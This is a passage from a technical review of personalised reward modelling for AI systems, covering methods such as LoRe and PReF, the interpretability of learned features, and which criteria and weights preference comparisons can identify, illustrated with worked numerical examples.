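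LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug had affected their published accuracies, so those figures are unreliable. The released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which added extra brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the existing reward model that supplied LoRe's inputs.

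Lee and colleagues found a similar result in a separate rerun. On PRISM, LoRe predicted 60.0 per cent of answers and a single shared model predicted 60.1. Their own method did somewhat better for new raters, with 61.6 per cent against 60.2 on PRISM and 62.4 against 60.4 on the Reddit summaries. But they changed the training loss as well as the weights, so these gains may not all come from learning what individual raters want.

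On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues' full model predicted about three percentage points more answers than the existing reward model. To test the individual weights, they set every δ_u to zero, which changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The result was the same when they removed the penalty on δ_u and when they tested only raters with at least 200 comparisons. For new raters, fitting individual weights to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even fitting them to 50 did not improve it.

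This null result could mean that the method cannot detect individual preferences, so the researchers tested it on artificial ones. Using the real PRISM responses, they removed the existing preference along one direction and created two groups of raters with opposite preferences along it. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so the method would have detected strong preferences of this kind. It could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings represent differently.

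Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 human volunteers. They inferred each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons, then asked the volunteers to choose between GPT-4o's default answers and versions adapted to those weights. The volunteers chose the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). But every test pair included a default answer, so the study could not show whether people preferred answers adapted to their own weights over answers adapted to someone else's. Some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

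### Interpreting the learned features

If the features corresponded to recognisable criteria, developers could show raters their weights and ask whether they seemed right, as the researchers did at Dow. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name PReF's features by giving GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resembled some of the seven attributes they had used to create 84 simulated raters. This is encouraging, but each simulated rater cared about only two clear-cut traits.

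With real raters, Eldagla and colleagues interpreted the shared reward rather than individual features, because mixing the features and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. An existing reward model represents each output as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the shared reward multiplies these by 4,096 coefficients, which define a direction. To find a comparable direction for a concept such as confidence, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed mainly in that respect, and averaged the differences between their lists of numbers.

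They then measured the cosine between the directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The shared direction matched seven of the 11 concepts better than chance, but the highest cosine, for confidence, was only 0.08. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine this small can be statistically significant and still leave most of the direction unexplained.

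The concept directions also depended on which AI model wrote the examples. When two models followed identical instructions, the average cosine between their directions for six concepts was 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so the angle between the two directions was slightly more than perpendicular. An analyst could therefore conclude that raters like repetition when using one model's examples and that they dislike it when using the other's.

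The researchers interpreted individual raters' directions only in simulations, where they knew the right answers. Even there, they matched only about half of the raters to the correct direction. Freedman (2026) also notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that such features are not inherently interpretable, but proposes that developers keep them as values change and periodically fit weights for new participants. This can work only if the original features cover what later participants care about.

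### Criteria with names and separate scores

Some developers choose the criteria first, which avoids the problem of interpreting them later. Barreto and colleagues describe a reward model of this kind by Go and colleagues. A language model scores each output on criteria written by people, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. With named criteria, developers could ask raters how important each one is and use the answers as weights.

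A weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Suppose a patient says that accuracy matters twice as much as plainness, and does judge answers that way using the pharmacologist's marks. The pharmacologist gives one answer 8 for accuracy and 4 for plainness, and gives another 7 for both. An AI judge gives the same marks for plainness but uses a scale twice as wide for accuracy, so it scores the first answer 16 and 4 and the second 14 and 7. If accuracy gets twice the weight of plainness, the second answer wins by 21 to 20 on the pharmacologist's marks, but the first wins by 36 to 35 on the AI judge's.

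| Calculation | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's judgement: 2 × accuracy + plainness, using the pharmacologist's marks | 20 | 21 |
| Stated weights: 2 × accuracy + plainness, using the AI's scores | 36 | 35 |
| Equal weights: accuracy + plainness, using the AI's scores | 20 | 21 |

The stated weights predict the wrong answer because accuracy's importance is counted twice, once in its weight and again in its wider scale. Equal weights predict the right answer here, but they could do worse if accuracy had a narrower scale, so this case doesn't show that equal weights are better in general.

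*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for AI judges. The judge answers whether an output meets each criterion, and its score for that criterion is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Let Δ_k be the average score on criterion k for outputs that meet it minus the average for those that do not. If the criterion has weight w_k, meeting it raises the expected total by w_kΔ_k, which is its effective weight. For one judge, Δ_k averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria, so equal weights gave some criteria far more influence than others.

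Dividing each criterion's scores by Δ_k made the rankings worse, although it would seem to solve the problem. The share of groups of outputs that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. One reason is that when Δ_k is small, the judge's scores often barely distinguish outputs that meet the criterion from those that don't, and dividing by a small number magnifies the judge's errors. Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each output met, so their experiments test how well the scores are combined rather than how well they predict people's preferences.

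The same problem can affect stated importance. A patient may truthfully say that accuracy matters most, but if all the answers are about equally accurate, differences in the accuracy scores will mostly come from the judge's errors. A large weight on accuracy would then make predictions worse.

Fitting the weights to the patient's comparisons corrects for the scale. In the example above, it would give equal weights on the AI's scores, which would predict the patient's choices well. But a developer who read those weights as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that the patient cared equally about accuracy and plainness. The radiotherapy weights were hard to interpret for the same reason.

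### Comparison with inverse multiobjective optimisation

Most steps of Dong and Zeng's procedure have a counterpart in these reward models.

| Part of the method | Dong and Zeng | Reward models with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Functions whose form the analyst chooses, with some unknown coefficients | Features that a neural network computes |
| Weights | A fixed list of possible weight vectors | A separate list of numbers for each rater |
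| Assignment | Match each decision to the weights whose best decision is nearest | Fit each rater's weights to that rater's comparisons |
| Refitting | Adjust the coefficients to fit the average decision in each group | Adjust the network to make the recorded answers more probable |
| Misfit | Squared distance between decisions | Negative logarithm of the answers' probability |

LoRe's released code alternates between fitting the weights and fitting the features, much as Dong and Zeng alternate between assignment and refitting. Reward basis decomposition adjusts the weights and features together. When the criteria are named, the developer holds the scores fixed and fits only the weights, which is closer to the radiotherapy studies.

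Training a reward model doesn't require solving the forward problem. Each time the criteria change, Dong and Zeng have to find the best decision for every set of weights on their list, which requires a description of all the available options. A reward model only has to score the two outputs in each comparison. Developers do have to solve the forward problem when they use the fitted weights to produce outputs. Barreto and colleagues, for example, used them to pick the best of up to 40 responses for each simulated rater.

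Dong and Zeng can also replace each group of decisions with its average because they measure squared distance. The logistic loss doesn't allow this, so training has to use the individual comparisons.

Both approaches produce a spread of weights across people, but the reward models' spread includes the errors in each rater's estimate. If many patients with w = 0.7 each compared A with B once, the unpenalised fit would give 71 per cent of them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, making patients with the same weight appear to disagree completely.

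### Predicting answers and recovering criteria

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts a rater's next answer. A model can do this well without recovering the rater's actual criteria. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters had 13 criteria, yet the model predicted well with 32 learned features. The number of features that predicts best may therefore differ from the number of things people care about.

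Eldagla and colleagues found a clearer example when they split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and trained a model on each. The two shared rewards gave outputs very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.92, and each model predicted the other half's answers almost as well as those of its own half. But the cosine between the two reward directions was only 0.37, so an analyst inferring the raters' criteria from the coefficients could describe the two halves quite differently.

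Good predictions may be enough for choosing among outputs like those in the training data. A developer who wants to tell raters what they care about, or to apply their weights to new kinds of output, also needs the criteria. The shared reward that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8 per cent of the answers in Community Alignment. The existing reward model predicted 63.6 per cent without further training, and a shared reward fitted to Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5 per cent. The two datasets have different raters and prompts, so the raters may have wanted different things. The PRISM model may also have learned patterns that predicted its own raters' answers without capturing the reasons for them.

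## Which criteria and weights the data can determine

Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error, but some quantities remain undetermined however many comparisons there are. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data but give the quantity different values prove that it is not identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats an ambiguity as harmless if every explanation that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, a developer may not need a patient's exact weights if all the weights that fit the data select the same answer.

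### One rater reveals only an overall score

In the earlier example, a developer who has the pharmacologist's marks and enough comparisons from a patient with w = 0.7 could work out the weights. Without the marks, the developer couldn't tell whether the patient weighed two criteria, five, or only one, such as general usefulness.

The developer could even invent a criterion and still fit the data perfectly. Suppose the developer guesses that length determines half of the patient's judgement, and gives A a length mark of 3. A mark of 10.8 on an invented second criterion, which carries the other half of the weight, would bring A's total to 6.9, the patient's actual score. The developer could choose second marks for the other answers in the same way.

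Comparisons provide more information about the criteria when raters weigh them differently. If one rater usually prefers A to C and another usually prefers C to A, they cannot both be following the same score. Even then, criteria that every rater weighs in the same ratio cannot be separated using the comparisons alone. If all raters care twice as much about accuracy as about safety, for example, the two criteria affect their comparisons only through a fixed blend.

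### Larger weights or less noise

To allow for raters who make more or fewer errors, we can add a number λ to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ × (A's score − B's score)).

A larger λ means fewer errors. Doubling every score and halving λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the product of λ and the scores. Developers usually set λ to 1, which sets the unit for the scores.

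When the developer knows the marks and requires the weights to sum to one, this ambiguity usually doesn't affect the weights. If the regression gives coefficients of 1.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for plainness, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and λ is 2.

Choices may not determine w and λ separately if the compared outputs are too alike. The marks of A, C and D each add up to 11, so among these three, an answer with one more mark for accuracy has one fewer for plainness. A patient with w = 0.7 and λ = 1 would choose A over C 94 per cent of the time and A over D 88 per cent of the time, and so would a patient with w = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. Comparing A with B, whose marks add up to 12, would distinguish the two patients, because the first would choose A 71 per cent of the time and the second 76 per cent.

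The unit also matters when a developer combines several people's scores. Suppose one rater chooses A over B 88 per cent of the time, and another chooses B over A 73 per cent of the time. With λ = 1 for both, A leads by two points for the first rater and trails by one for the second, so A has the higher average. But if the second rater's λ is 1/3, A trails by three points for that rater, and B has the higher average. The comparisons are consistent with either value of λ, so they can't determine which option has the higher average.

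*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which all raters share one reward. Each rater has a number, called trust, that multiplies the reward. Trust is close to zero for a rater who answers at random and negative for one who consistently answers the wrong way round. Setting the largest absolute trust value to 1 fixes the scale if the raters' comparisons overlap enough. But reversing the signs of both the reward and everyone's trust still leaves the predictions unchanged.

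That reversal would be harmless if the developer gave each person a separate reward, because the two sign changes cancel. But a system trained on the shared reward would learn to do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, their method identified the correct sign about 99 per cent of the time. The assumption makes sense when some raters are malicious or confused, but less so when people sincerely want opposite things.

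The amount of noise may also vary between outputs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse models that give each output an average reward r and a standard deviation s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of preferring the first output is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, provably changes none of these probabilities. So comparisons alone can't show whether two answers are both excellent or both dangerous.

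### Mixing the criteria

Suppose one rater weighs accuracy and plainness at 0.7 and 0.3, and another weighs them at 0.3 and 0.7. Call the two criteria a and b. A developer who doesn't know them could instead use two mixtures:

p = 0.8a + 0.2b and q = 0.2a + 0.8b.

If the first rater gives p and q weights of 5/6 and 1/6, and the second gives them weights of 1/6 and 5/6, every score stays the same.

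| Answer | a | b | p | q | First rater's score | Second rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The two descriptions would therefore produce the same comparisons for any pair of answers, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish them. But the first suggests two people with moderately different priorities, while the second suggests two who each care mainly about one thing.

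In both descriptions, each rater's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so LoRe's constraints don't rule out mixing. They only require each new criterion to be at least as extreme as the raters. The least extreme criteria the developer could use are the raters' own scores, 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.7b, which would give the first rater weights of 1 and 0 and the second 0 and 1. The developer could also choose criteria more extreme than a and b, such as 1.5a − 0.5b and 1.5b − 0.5a, which would give the first rater weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

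The data can still determine the raters' relative positions, as long as the weights sum to one and λ is fixed. A third rater who weights a and b equally is halfway between the other two, and also weights p and q equally. A developer can therefore learn that this rater's weights are a compromise between the others' without learning how much any of them cares about accuracy.

Without the constraints on the weights, any K independent combinations of K features would fit equally well, so Eldagla and colleagues interpreted only the shared reward.

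### Two problems with the same efficient set

Inverse multiobjective optimisation has the same difficulty. Dong and Zeng call a problem identifiable if no other θ gives an efficient set that contains the true one. Formally, for every other θ, some point in the true set must be a positive distance from the other set. A problem can fail this condition even when the two sets differ, because a larger set that contains the true one fits exact decisions equally well.

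They give two problems whose efficient sets are identical. Both have the same constraints as the earlier quadratic tests, and the first problem's criteria are twice those used there:

f₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ and f₂ = 2x₁² + x₂² − 12x₁ − 10x₂.

The second problem's criteria are

g₁ = 7x₁² + 11x₂² + 18x₁ and g₂ = 12x₁² + 6x₂² − 72x₁ − 60x₂.

(The paper prints 19x₁ in g₁, but its formulas for the solutions require 18x₁.)

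The second pair is a mixture of the first, since g₁ = 5f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = 6f₂. Someone who puts weight v on g₁ minimises 5v·f₁ + (6 − 5v)·f₂, which is equivalent to putting weight 5v/6 on f₁. A weight of 0.5 on f₁ therefore corresponds to a weight of 0.6 on g₁. Both weights lead to the decision x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4/3.

This covers weights on f₁ only up to 5/6. Above 5/6, as in the earlier tests, everyone chooses (0, 0), which is also the best choice for someone who cares only about g₁. Without the constraints, the second problem's efficient set would be only part of the first's. Decisions from the whole of the first set could then rule out the second problem, but decisions generated by the second problem could never rule out the first.

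The thermostat example also involved mixing. Apart from a constant, a preference for 22 degrees is an equal mixture of preferences for 16 and 28 degrees. Replacing 22 with 28 and halving each household's weight on warmth therefore leaves the predicted settings unchanged.

### Testing for other explanations

Dong and Zeng propose a test of identifiability. After fitting θ, the analyst generates many efficient decisions from the fitted model, then runs a second optimisation to find the parameters furthest from the fitted ones that would still make all of those decisions efficient. The test statistic is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of parameters. If it is above zero, the analyst concludes that the problem isn't identifiable.

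A result of zero is weaker evidence because the search tries only a finite list of weights. Suppose an analyst generates decisions from the first quadratic problem with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The second problem explains these decisions with weights of 0, 0.12, 0.24 and so on, so a search limited to multiples of 0.1 would miss it.

They applied the test to a linear problem in which people want as much as possible of three quantities, x₁, x₂ and x₃. None can be negative, and the constraints are

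x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 5 and x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 9.

The efficient set consists of two flat faces, one for each constraint. The researchers generated 20 noisy decisions, fitted three unknown linear criteria using 50 possible weight vectors, and required the coefficients of each criterion to sum to one. With the signs reversed so that more is better, the estimates were:

| Criterion | True coefficients | Estimated coefficients |
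|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 0.23, 0.16, 0.61 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 0.00, 0.33, 0.67 |

The estimated criteria gave exactly the right efficient faces, although none was close to a true criterion. A choice inside the first face is best only if the person's overall objective is proportional to x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and a choice inside the second only if it is proportional to x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. Any three criteria that could be weighted to give each of these objectives would therefore explain any number of these decisions.

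For another set of estimates, the test found an alternative that kept all 200 sampled decisions efficient and had a statistic of 4.31. The coefficients of each criterion sum to one, so the statistic can be at most 6 for three criteria. The alternative was therefore very different from the estimates.

The researchers then fixed the first two criteria at their true values and estimated only the third. They got 0.08, 0.08 and 0.85 instead of 0, 0 and 1, because the estimate could still include some of the other two criteria. They recovered the true third criterion only when they used 200 decisions, fixed the first two criteria and supplied the true weights behind every decision. For example, if someone weighs all three criteria equally and chooses a point inside the first face, the three criteria must add up to a multiple of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which determines the third when the other two are known.

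An analyst studying real people would seldom know so much. Partial knowledge can help in easier problems. Dong and Zeng report that they could recover the coefficients of x₂ in the first quadratic problem if they knew all the others. But when they left the coefficients of both x₁ and x₂ unknown in the earlier tests, knowing the squared terms was not enough to recover them.

### What "incomparable" answers add

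A single rater can reveal more than an overall score by sometimes answering "incomparable". In the model that Drago and colleagues use, the probability of this answer depends on how unequal the differences between two outputs are across the criteria. They prove what unlimited answers of this kind would determine:

- The sum of an output's values on all the criteria is identifiable, apart from a constant.
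- With two criteria, the individual values are identifiable except for the order of the criteria and the size of the gap between them.
- With three or more criteria, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the values fit equally well.

The theorem assumes that each criterion is a weighted sum of known features and that the rater sees a sufficiently varied set of pairs. With k features, the pairs must have at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences.

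The size of the gap between each answer's two values is ambiguous because the model multiplies it by γ, the rater's sensitivity to conflict. Halving every gap and doubling γ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table starts from the pharmacologist's marks with γ = 0.5 and gives the values that would fit the same answers if γ were larger.

| Answer | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2 | 7.25, 3.75 | 5.85, 5.15 |
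| B | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| C | 2, 9 | 3.75, 7.25 | 5.15, 5.85 |
| D | 4, 7 | 4.75, 6.25 | 5.35, 5.65 |

In the first two columns, all four answers are efficient. In the last column, B beats the other three on both criteria, so a developer who assumed γ was 5 would conclude that only B was worth giving. If the developer chose a γ that was too low, an answer that was no better than B on either criterion could seem better on one. For example, at γ = 0.125, an answer with true marks of 5.5 and 5 would get values of 6.25 and 4.25.

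Drago and colleagues recommend choosing a γ at least as high as the rater's true value. With two criteria, this guarantees that any output that is best under some weights on the learned criteria is also best under some weights on the true ones. However, the developer may find only part of the true range. If the gaps are half their true size, weights from 0 to 1 on the first learned criterion correspond to true weights from 0.25 to 0.75, so the developer would miss outputs that suit people who put more than 0.75 of the weight on either criterion.

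If we assume that, when one option is better on both criteria, raters are always more likely to state a clear preference than to answer "incomparable", then γ must be below about 0.71. This rules out the last two columns of the table but sets no lower limit on γ.

### Rotations with three criteria

Rotations can do more damage. Suppose the developer adds brevity as a third criterion, and the patient compares an answer marked 9, 6 and 6 with one marked 6 on all three. The first is more accurate and equally good on the other two criteria, so the second is not efficient.

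Suppose we now replace each mark with twice the answer's average mark minus the original mark. This is a half-turn around the line on which all three marks are equal. The first answer's marks become 5, 8 and 8, and the second's remain 6, 6 and 6. The differences between the two answers' marks still sum to 3 and are as unequal as before, so the model predicts the same responses from the patient. But the second answer now has the higher mark on the first criterion and seems efficient.

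A developer who trained a chatbot only on this first criterion would be using true weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The chatbot would learn to avoid accuracy, even though the model fitted every comparison perfectly.

Weights close to equal are safer. Drago and colleagues prove that the result is efficient on the true criteria if the developer doesn't underestimate γ and the weight vector is less than 1/√(d(d − 1)) from equal weights, where d is the number of criteria. With three criteria, this distance is about 0.41. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are within it, but 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are exactly at the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

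For more extreme weights on three criteria, the guarantee is only approximate. Another policy could improve every true criterion by up to a quarter of the largest range that any criterion has. The paper gives no comparable guarantee for extreme weights on four or more criteria. It conjectures that four possible answers can't identify an arbitrary number of criteria well enough to be useful.

### When an ambiguity changes the best policy

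Mixing doesn't matter if a developer wants the best output for a rater already in the data, because that rater's total score is the same in every description. It also doesn't change the average of several raters' scores, once the developer has decided how to scale them. In the mixing example, averaging the two raters gives equal weights on a and b, and B has the highest score.

The result can change if the developer averages the learned criteria instead. Suppose the developer uses 0.7a + 0.3b as the first criterion and b as the second. The first rater's weights are then 1 and 0, and the second's are 3/7 and 4/7, so both raters' scores are still correct. But weighting the two learned criteria equally gives 0.35a + 0.65b, and C wins instead of B. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of criteria.

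Mixing can also cause problems with new users. An answer marked 9.4 for accuracy and 0 for plainness is efficient on the original criteria, but A beats it on both p and q. Neither original rater would choose it, but a new user with a weight of 0.95 on accuracy would. The model could represent this user only with weights of 1.25 on p and −0.25 on q. If the developer requires non-negative weights, the model will give this user the wrong answer.

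For agents that take several actions in sequence and have a single reward, Skalse and colleagues prove that the best policies narrow the reward down only to the set of rewards that make the same actions best in every situation. These rewards can differ greatly, but the differences are harmless if the developer only wants an optimal policy in that environment. For example, adding a bonus for entering a room and subtracting it when the agent leaves, adjusted for the discount on later rewards, does not change which actions are best. Noisy comparisons between complete sequences of behaviour also leave this ambiguity, but they are enough to find the best policy if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known λ.

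Error-free comparisons give only the order of the options, whereas the frequency of errors can also reveal how far apart their scores are. The order is enough if the chatbot only has to give the top answer, but not if the developer has to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. For the patient with w = 0.7, the scores of A and C average 5.5, so B is better than the gamble. If A's score were 10, the order would be the same, but the gamble would average 7.05 and be better than B.

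The scale of the scores can matter even for a single rater. When developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, multiplying every score by four has the same effect as dividing τ by four. In the earlier example, this would raise the chatbot's chance of giving A from 62 to 97 per cent. Developers can compensate by adjusting τ, so this ambiguity is easier to manage than mixing.

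An ambiguity that is harmless in training may matter later. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes equally often, and demonstrations show only that its average reward is 5. The outcomes could be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0. The difference doesn't matter until the system is used somewhere the action always leads to the second outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward learned from data of this kind could give the action any average value.

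Comparisons of completed behaviour avoid this problem because the rater sees what happened. But they give no information about outcomes that never occur in training. If all the answers raters see are equally polite, for instance, their comparisons can't show how much they value politeness. If a later system produced rude answers, the reward for those answers would depend on whatever the network happened to learn.

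### Ways to settle the ambiguities

If the developer fixes a list of named criteria and each output's score on them, mixing and rotation are no longer possible, because only the weights remain unknown. Varied comparisons can then determine the weights relative to the scales of those scores. The list has to be complete, because the fitted weights may absorb the effect of any missing criterion that raters care about. Naming only some of the criteria may not be enough, as the three-objective experiment showed.

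Researchers can also ask raters about each criterion separately. Drago and colleagues cite work by Dai and colleagues that collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and other projects that ask for ratings of several attributes. Comparisons on accuracy alone would identify an accuracy score, except for its level and scale. Overall comparisons could then determine its weight. This is probably the most direct remedy for mixing, but it requires more answers, and raters have to be able to judge one criterion without being influenced by the others. If plain wording makes an answer seem more accurate to a rater, the accuracy score will already mix the two criteria.

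Developers could instead supply the weights. Drago and colleagues describe a method by Mu and colleagues in which the rater sees two behaviours and a numerical weighting, and says which behaviour is better under that weighting. This provides the information that ordinary comparisons lack. But the rater has to score each behaviour on each criterion and then combine the scores, which is much harder than choosing a favourite.

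If the developer knows the weights of a few raters, their scores can be enough to determine the criteria. With two criteria, two raters with different weights are enough. In the mixing example, the first rater scores A 0.9 higher than B, and the second scores it 1.9 lower. If the developer knows that their weights on accuracy are 0.7 and 0.3, A must have three more marks than B for accuracy and four fewer for plainness. If the raters wrongly reported weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the developer would calculate 1.8 more marks for accuracy and 2.8 fewer for plainness. The method therefore depends on raters reporting their weights accurately, which people find hard to do.

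The simplest case is a rater known to care about only one criterion, because that rater's score is the criterion, apart from its level and scale. For example, a developer could ask a pharmacologist to judge answers purely on accuracy. But the developer has to know which raters these are. In the mixing example, a developer who assumed that the most extreme raters in the data care about only one criterion would mistake 0.7a + 0.3b for accuracy.

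Anchor questions solve a different problem. Fang and colleagues add two labels to each answer, saying whether it is above a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7, and 84 per cent of judgements put an answer above the first and 16 per cent above the second. These percentages correspond to about one standard deviation above 4 and one below 7, so the answer's average is 5.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the average exceeds each threshold,

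s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

The two labels determine the level and scale of the rewards, which comparisons alone can't do. However, all raters have to use the same thresholds. If one rater calls an answer "good" much more readily than another does, the labels won't put their scores on a common scale.

Fang and colleagues created the labels for their experiments with an existing reward model or an AI judge. With one dataset, the anchored models ranked between 79.9 and 83.8 per cent of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same kind of model without anchors scored 78.7 per cent, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 79.4. But the models without anchors didn't get the extra labels in any form, so the gain may have come from the labelling models' knowledge rather than from a better-determined scale.

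Anchors on overall quality also do not make the criteria any less ambiguous. The two raters in the mixing example would give the same anchor labels whether the developer described their priorities with a and b or with p and q. The developer would have to ask separate anchor questions about accuracy and plainness to choose between these descriptions, and that again requires naming the criteria.

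## Telling different priorities apart from random error

People's choices differ partly because they have different priorities and partly because they make mistakes. Dong and Zeng present their method as a way to separate the interpretable part of people's decisions from the noise, but it removes only some of the noise. A comparison provides even less information for separating the two.

### Noise that looks like a difference in weights

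Suppose four households care equally about warmth and the heating bill. If 22 degrees is comfortable, each does best at 19, but they carelessly set their thermostats to 18, 18.5, 19.5 and 20. An analyst who assumed they shared one objective would average the settings, get 19, and correctly treat the differences as noise. The loss in Dong and Zeng's method measures only the distance to the efficient set, and every setting from 16 to 22 is efficient. An analyst using this method would wrongly conclude that nobody had made an error and that the households' weights on warmth were 1/3, 5/12, 7/12 and 2/3.

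The method can detect some of the noise when a decision has more than one variable. In the quadratic experiment, where the efficient set was a curve, the loss at the true criteria was 0.0227. The noise in each of the two variables was spread evenly over a range of 0.5, so the average squared size of the combined noise was 2 × 0.5²/12, or 0.0417. The method therefore identified about 55 per cent of the noise as error and attributed the other 45 per cent to differences in weights.

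This is roughly the result expected from the geometry. The noise had the same variance in every direction, and each point on a curve has one direction along it and one across it. A long, straight efficient set would absorb exactly half of the noise and leave a loss of 0.0208. The actual loss was slightly higher, probably because the curve has ends, and noise that pushes a decision past an end adds to the loss.

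Adding criteria usually gives the efficient set more dimensions, so it absorbs more noise, while adding decision variables reduces the share of noise it absorbs. The eight stocks in the portfolio experiment gave investors seven independent choices, so with two criteria the efficient set would absorb only about a seventh of any noise that was equally large in every direction.

Mistaking random error for different priorities matters less when people's decisions are far apart. In the quadratic experiment, noise along the curve would move the inferred weight of someone with a true weight of 0.5 by about 0.02, which is small compared with a spread from 0 to 1. But if everyone had had a weight of 0.5, an analyst with a long enough list of weights would have found small differences in priorities that did not exist.

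We need a second decision from the same person to tell different priorities apart from random error. If a household chooses 18 degrees one day and 20 the next in the same weather, its priorities probably haven't changed, so the difference is random error. Dong and Zeng's theorem on recovering individual weights assumes there is no such error, so the problem doesn't arise.

Different priorities are especially hard to tell apart from random error in pairwise comparisons. Unless one output is better on every criterion, either answer is correct under some weights, so error can't be measured as distance from an efficient set. Developers instead describe the noise with the Bradley–Terry model, and they usually pool everyone's answers.

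### A pooled reward model ranks by average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' answers but isn't available to the reward model. It could be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater had in mind, or a random lapse.

A pooled reward model provably ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule, if data are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each output any score. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other available outputs.

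We can see why from the condition for the best fit. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each output a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all outputs b.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. If we count half a win for each output against itself, the left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every output, so an output that wins more often must have a higher score.

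This ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by average reward. Suppose 40 per cent of patients care only about accuracy, the other 60 per cent put a weight of 0.3 on it, and everyone's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Answer | Score for the 40% | Score for the 60% | Average score | Average win rate against the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4.1 | 6.06 | 45% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 58% |
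| C | 2 | 6.9 | 4.94 | 49% |
| D | 4 | 6.1 | 5.26 | 48% |

Answer A has the highest average score but the lowest win rate, so the reward model would rank it last. The patients who care only about accuracy score A at least three points above every other answer. A three-point lead already wins 95 per cent of comparisons, so a larger lead can hardly raise the win rate.

Random error alone need not cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each output's score varies independently around its average with the same distribution, Borda count and average reward give the same ranking, under a mild further condition. When people weigh priorities differently, their scores don't vary in this way. The patients who care only about accuracy score A 2.94 points above its average and C 2.94 points below, but they score B at its average. A developer who mistakes different priorities for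 noise may therefore train the chatbot to give the wrong answer.

The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer shows. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could have altered the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

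An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using Borda count even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences. Under Borda count, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, which is another reason an answer may differ from what a rater really thinks.

### An experiment with two hidden criteria

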